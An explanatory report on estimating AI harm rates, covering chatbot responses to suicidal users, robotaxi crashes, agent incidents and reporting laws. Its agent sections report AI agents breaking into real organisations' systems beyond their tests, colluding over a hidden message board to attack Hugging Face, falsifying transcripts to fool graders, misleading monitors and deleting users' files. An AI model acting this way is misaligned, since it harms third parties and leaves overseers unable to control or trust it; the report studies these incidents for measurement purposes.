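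The lack of a human baseline may be the hardest problem to solve. Police and road agencies were recording crashes and miles long before robotaxis existed. Nobody has comparable records of how often friends give dangerous medical advice, so even if we measured a chatbot's harm rate perfectly, we wouldn't know whether people would be safer asking a friend.

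## Can harm rates be worked out for chatbots and AI agents?

Mengesha and colleagues, whose searches for chatbot and self-harm incidents supplied several of the counts above, have also tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people at risk. They estimated harm and exposure separately for two years and checked which grew faster. The evidence is patchier for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer. A few of the 2026 disclosures about misbehaving agents give the number of runs the company searched, so a crude rate can be calculated.

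### How the method works

An analyst starts with a *monitoring question* that has four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. "Is AI driving people to self-harm?" leaves all four open. It could mean deaths or bad answers, among teenagers in one country or among everyone. If the question is too narrow, many incidents will match it only partly, and the analyst should consider widening it.

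The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using the best evidence available:

1. a direct measurement, such as the crash reports that companies must file
2. a combination of partial sources, such as a survey on scam calls and a census
3. a range suggested by experts, if public figures can't support even a rough estimate
4. no estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

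We can only be as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases usually contribute little, because they only provide a lower bound for the harm estimate, and that bound tends to be far below the estimate itself.

The two trends together give one of four classes:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
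| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" sounds too reassuring, because total harm can still be growing, as injuries did in the town where cycling became safer. If the data are too weak to show either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable", which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a finding.

They also convert uncertainty about the estimates into weights for the classes. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of random values within these limits and records how often they fall in each class.

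### Harmful conversations about suicide

The main example is the number of conversations each year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

The AIM counts for 2024 and 2025 (8 and 77 raw matches, or one and three cases after cleaning) are little help here, since a bad response rarely makes the news unless somebody gets hurt. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from usage figures:

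1. They took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, assumed that 18% were in the US, and scaled the result up to all chatbots using shares of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%. That is the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
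3. They multiplied by the share of such conversations in which ChatGPT gives an "undesired" response. Working from OpenAI's test results, they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

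Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper inverts the division, printing 3/1.7, which would be an increase. With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the model assigns a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

With the inputs that produced the 58.6%, the harm rate falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of the random draws and rises by more than that in 14%. Mengesha and colleagues adjust for draws that disagree about the direction by subtracting the 14% from the 82%, dividing the remaining 69% or so among the four classes, and calling the rest unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that the harm rate fell. The adjustment treats random error cautiously, but it doesn't address the possibility that the estimates started from the wrong kind of data.

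### Where the falling rate comes from

Nobody counted harmful conversations in 2024 or 2025. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed failure rate, so when they divide harm by exposure, they get that rate back. The 60% for 2024 is the rate they assumed. The 33% for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of the year. The calculation shows only that ChatGPT did better on OpenAI's tests.

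Those tests are a poor guide to the level of harm. OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If ChatGPT failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations about suicide as in the tests, the number of harmful conversations would be 240,000 in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, instead of 2.4 million and 4 million.

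The trend would still hold if the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally, but they may not. For example, two models might each fail in 10 of 100 conversations, but in mostly different ones. If a company builds its test from the 10 conversations where the old model failed, the old model scores zero. The new model will probably pass about nine of the ten, even though it is no safer overall. OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures, if any, it used to choose its conversations.

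OpenAI's own comparisons also differ in size:

- In an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.
- Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, the older model that ChatGPT used by default until August 2025.
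- In real use, OpenAI estimates that responses which don't fully comply with its guidelines on self-harm became 65% less common.

The last of these is the most relevant, because it comes from actual conversations. It roughly supports the assumed drop from 20% to 8% in October, if OpenAI was comparing the new version with the August one, as a footnote suggests. But most of the assumed improvement is the earlier drop from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The total drop, from 60% to 8%, is a reduction of 87%, much more than the 52% the clinicians found.

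If we instead use the clinicians' figure, and assume that undesired responses fell by 52% in August 2025 and stayed at that level, harm per conversation would be only about 30% lower in 2025 than in 2024. With the same uncertainty factors, the model would then give slightly more than half of the weight to "unclassifiable". The conclusion therefore depends on which of OpenAI's comparisons we use.

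An "undesired" response also isn't an injury. A sympathetic reply that leaves out a crisis line might fail OpenAI's test without making anyone worse off. Even the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

### Is it always 0.15%?

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month from January 2024. ChatGPT had 850 million weekly users by December 2025, and 0.15% of them would be nearly 1.3 million people. An error in this figure affects exposure and harm equally, so it mostly cancels out of the harm rate, but not out of total harm. If the share had doubled between 2024 and 2025 because people became more willing to confide in chatbots, harmful conversations would have more than tripled instead of growing by two-thirds.

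Even the current share is hard to measure, because such conversations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 1,900 people, nearly twice the true number. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people at risk. OpenAI has said in another post that a classifier it uses to block harmful content sometimes underestimates how serious that content is. If the detector behind the 0.15% does the same, the true share could be higher. OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially".

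OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This measures something different from the share of users affected, since someone in distress may send hundreds of messages or only one. To calculate a rate per conversation, an analyst has to guess how many conversations those users and messages represent. Mengesha and colleagues in effect assume one relevant conversation per affected user per week.

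### Chatbots from other companies

ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots fell to about 60% over the two years, so by the end of 2025 around 40% of the estimate concerned other companies' products. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026. The calculation assumes that these other products improved when ChatGPT did and by the same amount. If the other products had instead stayed at 60%, harm per conversation across all chatbots would have fallen by only a little over a quarter.

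An average can also hide how high the risk is for the most vulnerable people. Most of the widely reported suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Many teenagers use chatbots that play a character, and companies often design these to agree with the user. Character.AI, the largest such service, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. A service of that size could become much more dangerous to teenagers without much changing an estimate for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users.

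On the same assumptions, there were about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, around 600,000 in July 2025, and about 130,000 again in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that total harm was increasing, which is true of the yearly totals. But if their assumptions are right, the monthly total had fallen steeply by the end of 2025. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

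Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in this case as medium, but low would be fairer, because no source counts the harm and the main input is a set of test scores that OpenAI says don't represent real use. ChatGPT still quite likely became better at handling these conversations, since the automated tests, the clinicians' assessments and OpenAI's estimate from real use all indicate improvement. The size of the improvement is unclear, and all three pieces of evidence come from OpenAI.

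### A case with real counts, and three without an answer

The method works better when someone else has counted the harms. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues used 537 crash reports to the road-safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

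The 2025 mileage is partly a guess, because it depends on whether Waymo drives 49% or 68% of all driverless miles. But the rate would be below 9.4 either way, at about 4.3 with the lower share and 7.4 with the higher one. A bigger worry is that the looser reporting rules from June 2025 would have lowered the count on their own.

For three other questions, Mengesha and colleagues declined to give an answer:

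- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** In data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the firm was unknown in about 70% of cases, so the fall may be noise. Nobody knows how many attacks failed.
- **Wrongful arrests after facial recognition.** The AIID suggested 6 such arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, but the American Civil Liberties Union documented two in each year. For exposure, there was only an extrapolated share of cities whose police use the technology, which doesn't show how often they use it.
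- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had no such breakdown for 2024. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body, and there is no count of how many people saw a deepfake and ignored it.

In the deepfake case they thought it more likely than not that exposure had grown faster than harm, which would make the trend "mitigating". They still refused to classify it, because they couldn't put numbers on either trend. That restraint is one of the best features of the method. (The paper's main text also mentions a result for voice-clone fraud, but its appendix contains no such calculation.)

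### Claude's attacks on real companies

For agents, a natural unit of exposure is the *run*, one attempt at a task. The developer keeps a transcript of what the agent wrote and did, so it can search old runs for harm that nobody noticed at the time.

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had broken out of a test, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. Its exercise was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Claude had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

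In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, one of which contained another break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The new scan found the same seven runs and nothing else of similar severity.

| Search | Runs with a break-in | Searched | Break-ins per million |
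|---|---|---|---|
| July | 6 | 141,006 runs | 43 |
| Wider scan | 7 | About 481 million transcripts | 0.015 |

The wider scan counted one more break-in, but the rate fell by a factor of about 2,900, even though Claude's behaviour was the same in both calculations. The wider scan added an enormous number of transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was much less likely. It also included subagent logs, so a single run could account for several transcripts.

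The July rate is closer to what a safety engineer needs, which is how often Claude attacks a real system when it has been told to hack something and the internet is open by mistake. But the rate's denominator is probably still too large. The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude *could* have gained access, and Anthropic doesn't say in how many the connection was actually open. If it was open in 1,000 runs, the rate would be 0.6%.

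Anthropic also recreated one of the incidents as a test. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, was willing to take a severely harmful action in that test about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved in such ways about 30% of the time in Anthropic's recreated scenarios. These rates are compatible with 0.015 per million because they describe what happens once a rare and dangerous situation has arisen. Predicting the number of break-ins would also require knowing how often such situations arise in real use. The recreated scenarios are also simulations, and the newer models took harmful actions only after they said they thought they were in one.

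Chance adds further uncertainty. Four of the seven runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so it is safer to count the seven as four independent incidents. A count of four is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about one to ten. The runs were also unusually long, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. An agent that works for 30 hours has many more chances to do harm than one that answers a question in a minute, but both count as one run.

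The scan could have missed several kinds of harm:

- The filter looked for signs of internet access, so an agent that deleted files or deceived its users without going online might not have been flagged.
- Anthropic reports finding nothing else of "similar or worse severity", which leaves open how many milder cases there were.
- Claude did the reviewing, and a model's reasoning can mislead another model. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case, because its reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

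The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, though Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Waiting for reports from victims would have been a much worse way to find incidents. Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the break-in.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

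The share of agents that joined the attack can be estimated only roughly, at 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000. Among the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in quickly. The average rate therefore greatly understates how likely an agent was to join once it had found the board.

These agents also weren't independent. One agent set up the main message board, others recruited and gave orders, and a single discovery about Hugging Face's systems drew in hundreds of agents. If the first agent hadn't created the board, there might have been no attack. The attack could count as 700 harmful runs or as one incident, and we can't predict the next test from either number. A rate per run works best when one run's failure doesn't affect the others.

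The kind of task mattered too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents given one of these tasks were therefore much more likely to end up on the board, and a test with fewer of them might have had a far lower rate of misbehaviour.

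OpenAI's account doesn't give the total number of runs. It shows the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour during training only in charts, and reports that the tendency to attack computer systems can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether a 100-fold fall leaves one attack in 1,000 runs or one in a billion.

The transcripts were less reliable than Anthropic's appear to have been. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought was grading them, and Wijk and colleagues found that they had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI's usual monitors were not running on these tests. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but the warning didn't reach the people who handled the security problem in July.

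### Lists of agent incidents

Most other disclosures can't give even a rough rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept only the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them published by Anthropic. A company that publishes detailed reports gives METR more to collect, so the count doesn't show that Anthropic's agents behave worst. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

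OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new reporting framework in September 2026, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It disclosed four more in October, including two "critical" incidents that it didn't discover or disclose until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). These counts can't show whether agents misbehaved more often in one month than in another, because they depend on when OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish.

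Incidents in ordinary use are at least as hard to put into a rate. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in AIM, covers developers' reports that the model had deleted their files and databases without permission. Turning such reports into a rate would require knowing how many people had used the model for this kind of work. Tests before release may not provide a rate either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model because it had failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught.

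Outsiders have also found cases that were missing from OpenAI's public record. The Nightingale collective, a research group, documented agents that had made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki about coding. OpenAI had known for weeks but hadn't disclosed it because it considered the event "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reported that within days, researchers had identified more websites where apparent OpenAI agents had acted without permission. A list of the ways agents can fail can reasonably leave out similar events, but it then can't be used to measure how often agents fail.

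## What usage data would be needed, and who could supply it?

Before anyone can divide AI harms by use, somebody has to decide what counts as one use. Miles are an obvious unit for cars, but health care has at least three candidates. Santoro, who advises a joint project on measuring AI incidents, describes them from the finest to the coarsest:

- each **model output**, such as a risk score, even if no clinician ever sees it
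- each **AI-assisted decision**, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds
- each **patient encounter** during which an AI system is active in any way

The injury rate depends on which unit of use is counted. If a hospital has 10,000 encounters, 30,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million outputs in a year, and six injuries in which AI played a part, the rate is 600 injuries per million encounters, 200 per million decisions or 3 per million outputs.

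Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives a visit in which AI drafted a letter the same weight as one in which it suggested the diagnosis. Outputs are the hardest to connect with harms, because a single hospital stay can produce hundreds of them and current records don't show which one led to an injury. According to Santoro, hospitals could count decisions directly if their electronic records flagged the ones AI had informed, but most records don't.

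Decisions are probably the best of the three units for judging most tools, since an output that nobody acts on rarely hurts a patient. But they don't work for alarms, because when a monitor fails to alert a nurse, there is no recommendation and so no decision to count. A better unit for alarms is the number of hours patients spend on the monitor.

Other uses of AI have similar choices:

| | Fine unit | Middle unit | Coarse unit |
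|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Model output | AI-assisted decision | Patient encounter |
| Chatbots | Reply | Conversation | Weekly user |
| Hiring tools | Score | Applicant whom the tool helped to reject or advance | Employer that uses the tool |
| Agents | Command or other action | Run | Customer |

For hiring, the only available figures count employers, which is the coarsest unit. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report estimating that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, and that more than 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for the first cut. Some of these systems may be little more than keyword filters. Even if they all used AI, a company with 200 applicants would count as much as one with 2 million. Nobody knows how many decisions about applicants the software shaped, which is the number that matters. Employers don't have to disclose it,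 and vendors don't report it.

### A ranking that depends on the unit

The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison between two products. Here are two invented chatbots:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Conversations per user | 10 | 100 |
| Harms | 20 | 50 |
| Harms per million users | **20** | 50 |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | **0.5** |

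A is safer per user and B is safer per conversation. Both companies could truthfully advertise the safer product.

Which rate is more useful depends on what causes the harm. If each conversation carries its own small risk, for example because the chatbot occasionally recommends a dangerous dose, the rate per conversation is the right one. If B's users, who have 100 million conversations a year, moved to A and kept their habits, they would suffer about 200 harms a year instead of 50.

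If the harm comes from the relationship with the chatbot, the rate per user may be a better measure than the rate per conversation. Some people might become dependent on a chatbot over several months, and splitting the same hours into more conversations wouldn't protect them. B might even be causing the heavy use that lowers its rate per conversation.

A company could test this with its own logs by comparing people who had about 50 conversations with people who had about 150. The risk grows with conversations if the second group has three times as many harms per person, but not if both groups have the same number per person. The test isn't conclusive, because heavy users may already have been lonelier or more ill, but it is better than letting each company choose the unit that makes it look best. If the result is unclear, companies could publish the rate both per person and per conversation.

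Neither rate shows the total harm, which is 50 for B and 20 for A.

### Trivial uses and hidden groups

A company can lower its rate without preventing any harm by adding uses that were never dangerous. Suppose B's owner builds the chatbot into a phone, where people use it to set timers. That adds 400 million conversations with no harms. Fifty people still get hurt, but the rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 harms per million conversations.

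When usage is counted in small units, such as single outputs, the harm rate is especially easy to lower without reducing harm, even unintentionally. If a hospital's software recalculates each patient's risk score every minute instead of every hour, it produces 60 times as many outputs, and harms per output fall by 98% even if the number of harms stays the same.

The remedy is to count only uses in which the harm could happen. For dangerous doses, those are conversations about medicines. Someone has to identify these conversations and may misclassify some, but the resulting count is usually still more informative than an exact count of all uses.

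Averages also hide high-risk groups such as teenagers. B's 50 harms might break down like this:

| | Conversations | Harms | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 5 million | 30 | 6 |
| Adults | 95 million | 20 | 0.21 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 50 | 0.5 |

Teenagers' conversations are almost 30 times as risky as adults', which the 0.5 figure doesn't show. Santoro argues that a health-care denominator without a breakdown by race, gender, insurance status and type of care would be "algorithmic bias in a new bottle". Likewise, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants overall could be rejecting 4% of the majority and 9% of a minority that makes up a fifth of applicants.

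Usage data needs to be broken down by model version for the same reason. If B's owner tried a new model in 10 million of the conversations and 20 of the harms happened there, the new model's rate was 2 per million, six times that of the old one. With only a yearly average, nobody would discover this until the new model had replaced the old one everywhere. The data also needs to be broken down by task. Driver assistance looks safe because people use it mostly on motorways, and a breakdown by task prevents the same mistake with AI.

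The harms can be divided only so finely. Five age groups, four kinds of task and three versions make 60 combinations, so B's 50 harms would average less than one per combination, and chance would dominate almost every rate. Usage is plentiful enough to split this way, so it makes sense to record it in fine detail and combine groups later, when the harms are too few to separate.

### A minimum record

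A usable rate needs at least eight pieces of information. The example is an invented chatbot that sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine:

| Item | Example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit, and number of uses | 12 million conversations about medicines | The developer if it runs the model on its own servers, otherwise the business that does |
| Period | July to September | Whoever keeps the logs |
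| System version | The model, plus the instructions and filters around it | The developer knows the model, and the business that built the product knows the rest |
| Setting | A consumer app, not a hospital | The business that built the product |
| User group | Adults and under-18s | That business in part, and survey researchers |
| Matching definition of harm | A reply that recommends more than the maximum safe dose | Ideally a regulator, so that companies use the same one |
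| Search method | Software flags replies, then pharmacists read them | Whoever did the search |
| Estimated share of harms detected | 80% | Whoever did the search, with a check by an outside auditor |

If the search found 48 dangerous replies, the estimated total is 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60, and the rate is 60 ÷ 12 million, or 5 per million conversations. This rate doesn't measure injuries, which hospitals and poison centres are more likely to know about than the developer.

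The share detected is the hardest item to obtain, and it is easy to leave out. Pharmacists could read a random sample of the conversations that the software didn't flag. But in this example the software missed only 12 replies in 12 million conversations, or 1 per million. If pharmacists read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing, the rule of three would show only that the software missed fewer than about 300 per million.

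An auditor could estimate the share of cases the search detects with less work by planting 200 conversations with dangerous doses in the logs. If the search finds 160 of them, the share is about 80%. The planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case 80% is too high and the true rate is above 5 per million. Even so, reporting the estimate with this caveat is more useful than giving no estimate of how many harms the search missed.

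For many products, no single organisation holds the whole record. If a tutoring app is built on another company's model, the model's developer can count requests, the app's maker knows that the users are children, and a school or parent may be the first to notice a harm. Contracts could require the app's maker to send counts to the model's developer without sending any conversations. In hospitals, the model's developer may have only the version number.

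To find out whether AI caused the bad outcomes, hospitals would also need the same record for similar decisions made without AI, as Santoro points out. They already hold most of that data, because they treat both groups of patients.

### Rules that already require exposure estimates

The FDA abandoned its attempt to collect denominators for devices, but European regulators went ahead with theirs. Article 86 of the EU's medical device regulation, headed *Periodic safety update report* (2020), has applied since May 2021 to every device above the lowest risk class, whether or not it contains AI. Throughout a device's life, its manufacturer must report its sales volume, an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using it and, "where practicable", how often they use it.

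The Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding *Guidance on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR)* (2022), written by national representatives, addresses many of the problems that made the American rule fail. Manufacturers can count units shipped, devices implanted, machines still in service or, for reusable devices, "episodes of use". They should also estimate how many patients encountered the device, because one CT scanner serves many people a day, while one operation may use several bone screws. Where it makes sense, they should give both the number and the rate of serious incidents. They update the report every year for the riskier classes and every two years for class IIa, the lowest class that requires one.

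The UK's *Standardised format for periodic safety update report (PSUR)* (2025) has a section headed "Device exposure information", with tables of device use in the UK and worldwide over four successive years, and of use by patients grouped by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, other illnesses and where they use the device. Manufacturers should also explain how accurate they expect their estimates to be. This is a sensible response to the complaint that exact figures don't exist, since a rough number with a stated margin of error is enough for most purposes.

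In 2012, regulators and companies agreed on E2C(R2), an international format for periodic drug-safety reports. It includes a section on estimated exposure, which covers both patients in trials and patients who take the drug after it goes on sale.

These rules are good evidence that companies can supply estimates, but weaker evidence that those estimates are accurate. Outsiders can't check them because the device reports are "not publicly visible" in the EU's database, according to a presentation by BSI, an organisation that certifies devices. For many lower-risk devices, manufacturers don't upload the report and only have to produce it on request.

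Another weakness is that the Coordination Group wants each manufacturer to use the same unit throughout its report but lets different manufacturers choose different units. If two companies each had 100 scanners that performed 500,000 scans and had 10 incidents, one could report 10 incidents per 100 scanners and the other 20 per million scans. Both would be following the guidance, but nobody could compare the two rates without further data.

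An AI version would need a fixed unit of use for each type of system. It should not count downloads as use, although the British format lists an app's downloads among its examples of real-world data.

### Do AI incident laws require usage figures?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require a company reporting an incident to say how much people used its system.

| Law | Who must report | Usage figure in the incident report | When it applies |
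|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | No, only the estimated number of users affected (draft form) | Formally August 2026, in practice mostly from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | No | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | No | January 2027 |

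**High-risk systems in the EU** include software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for reporting their failures. It has fields for the software version, the dates of the incident and its detection, and the "estimated number of users affected". The number affected is only the numerator of a failure rate. If a faulty update affected 300 people, the form won't show whether the system had 1,000 users or 10 million.

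The form also has a disclaimer that reporting an incident doesn't establish that the system failed or caused it. This makes companies more willing to report, but a count of European reports would, like the FDA's, include incidents with unverified causes and lack a denominator.

The European Commission announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that the reporting duty would apply from August 2026, and Santoro gave the same date in April 2026. But in July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

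Article 73, which contains the duty to report, formally applies now. The postponement doesn't mention it, and *Entry into Force and Application*, the amended article on dates, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk. The Act also exempts most systems already on sale when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. So probably very few companies have to file such reports yet.

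The exemption will also complicate any future incident rates. If a hiring tool goes on sale in 2026 and its maker never redesigns it, its failures may never enter the official count, so its uses shouldn't enter the denominator either. Dividing reported incidents by all AI hiring decisions in Europe would make the technology look safer than it is.

**The most powerful general-purpose models** have been under a separate duty since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which lists nine kinds of information for a serious incident report. These include the model, the harm, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but not usage. The Commission's separate form for these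 models, published in November 2025, follows that list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

The ninth item, which comes closest to a rate, covers patterns from the developer's own monitoring that may be connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". A developer could report 40 near misses in a million relevant conversations, but it could also report the 40 alone. The code also lets developers put several similar incidents into one report, so anyone who counts reports could repeat the mistake that people make with the FDA's summary reports.

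**California's SB 53** took effect at the start of 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on the legal website Counsel Stack. The state's first yearly report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. The state will anonymise the incidents, so readers won't be able to match them with a company's usage figures even where those exist.

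**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on the same day. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The incident report the act requires has the same four parts as California's, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. But New York's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator might be able to add usage figures to the report without a new law, although nothing suggests that it plans to.

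Leaving out usage data is easier to defend in the two state laws than in the EU's rules on high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues describe the state laws as covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. One such event is reason enough to act, however many people used the model safely. With a biased hiring tool, though, a regulator has to know whether 50 complaints came from 500 applicants or 5 million.

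Incident reports are also the wrong place for most usage data. The EU's code gives developers between two and 15 days to file their initial report, depending on the harm, which is too little time to compile careful statistics. And if only companies with incidents report their usage, the regulator learns nothing about the systems that people used safely. The FDA's abandoned rule had the same flaw. A periodic report from every covered company, like the one for European devices, would avoid both problems.

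The EU may not need a new law to get usage data. Article 72 of the AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after a system goes on sale. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify a method, so the Commission could recommend one that includes measuring exposure.

The July 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, order a company to provide information about a system the office supervises. The office can fine the company for incorrect or misleading answers. These systems include chatbots whose makers also developed the underlying model. The office seems able to use this power to order usage figures during an investigation, but it might not be able to demand them from every company every year.

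According to Santoro, current US federal health rules require descriptions of training data and of how companies manage bias, but not counts of use. In April 2026 the health department was proposing to remove some of those requirements.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies may object that detailed usage figures would help their competitors. Total user numbers are seldom much of a secret, since AI companies often announce them when they are growing. But a rival could learn a lot from monthly figures on how many hospitals use a product and what they use it for.

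Companies could publish usage as a range. If B's owner disclosed only that people had between 50 and 100 million conversations, B's 50 harms would give a rate between 0.5 and 1 per million. That twofold uncertainty is small compared with a tenfold uncertainty about how many harms people reported. Ranges are less useful for tracking trends, because use could grow from 55 to 95 million conversations within the same range. If the number of harms stayed constant, the rate would fall by 42% and nobody outside the company would know.

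The exact figures could therefore go to a regulator in confidence, as European device reports do. SB 53 similarly requires California to set up a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But if the regulator published a count of 50 harms and a rate of exactly 0.5 per million conversations, anyone could work out that there were 100 million conversations. It could prevent this by publishing a rounded rate or a range.

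If companies file usage data confidentially, researchers can't check the regulator's conclusions, and users get little help comparing products. As a compromise, the regulator could publish older figures in full, because a two-year-old breakdown is much less useful to a competitor but still useful for studying trends. Companies may also trust some agencies more than others. Wei and Heim compare incident reporting systems run by regulators with systems run by agencies that have no power to punish, and usage data could go to either.

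Privacy is a more serious problem for breakdowns than for totals. A total of 12 million conversations reveals nothing about anyone, but a breakdown showing that one 16-year-old from a small ethnic minority used a mental-health app in a particular town could identify that person. Under the British device format, nobody should be able to identify a patient from the report, directly or indirectly. Companies can usually meet that standard by merging small groups.

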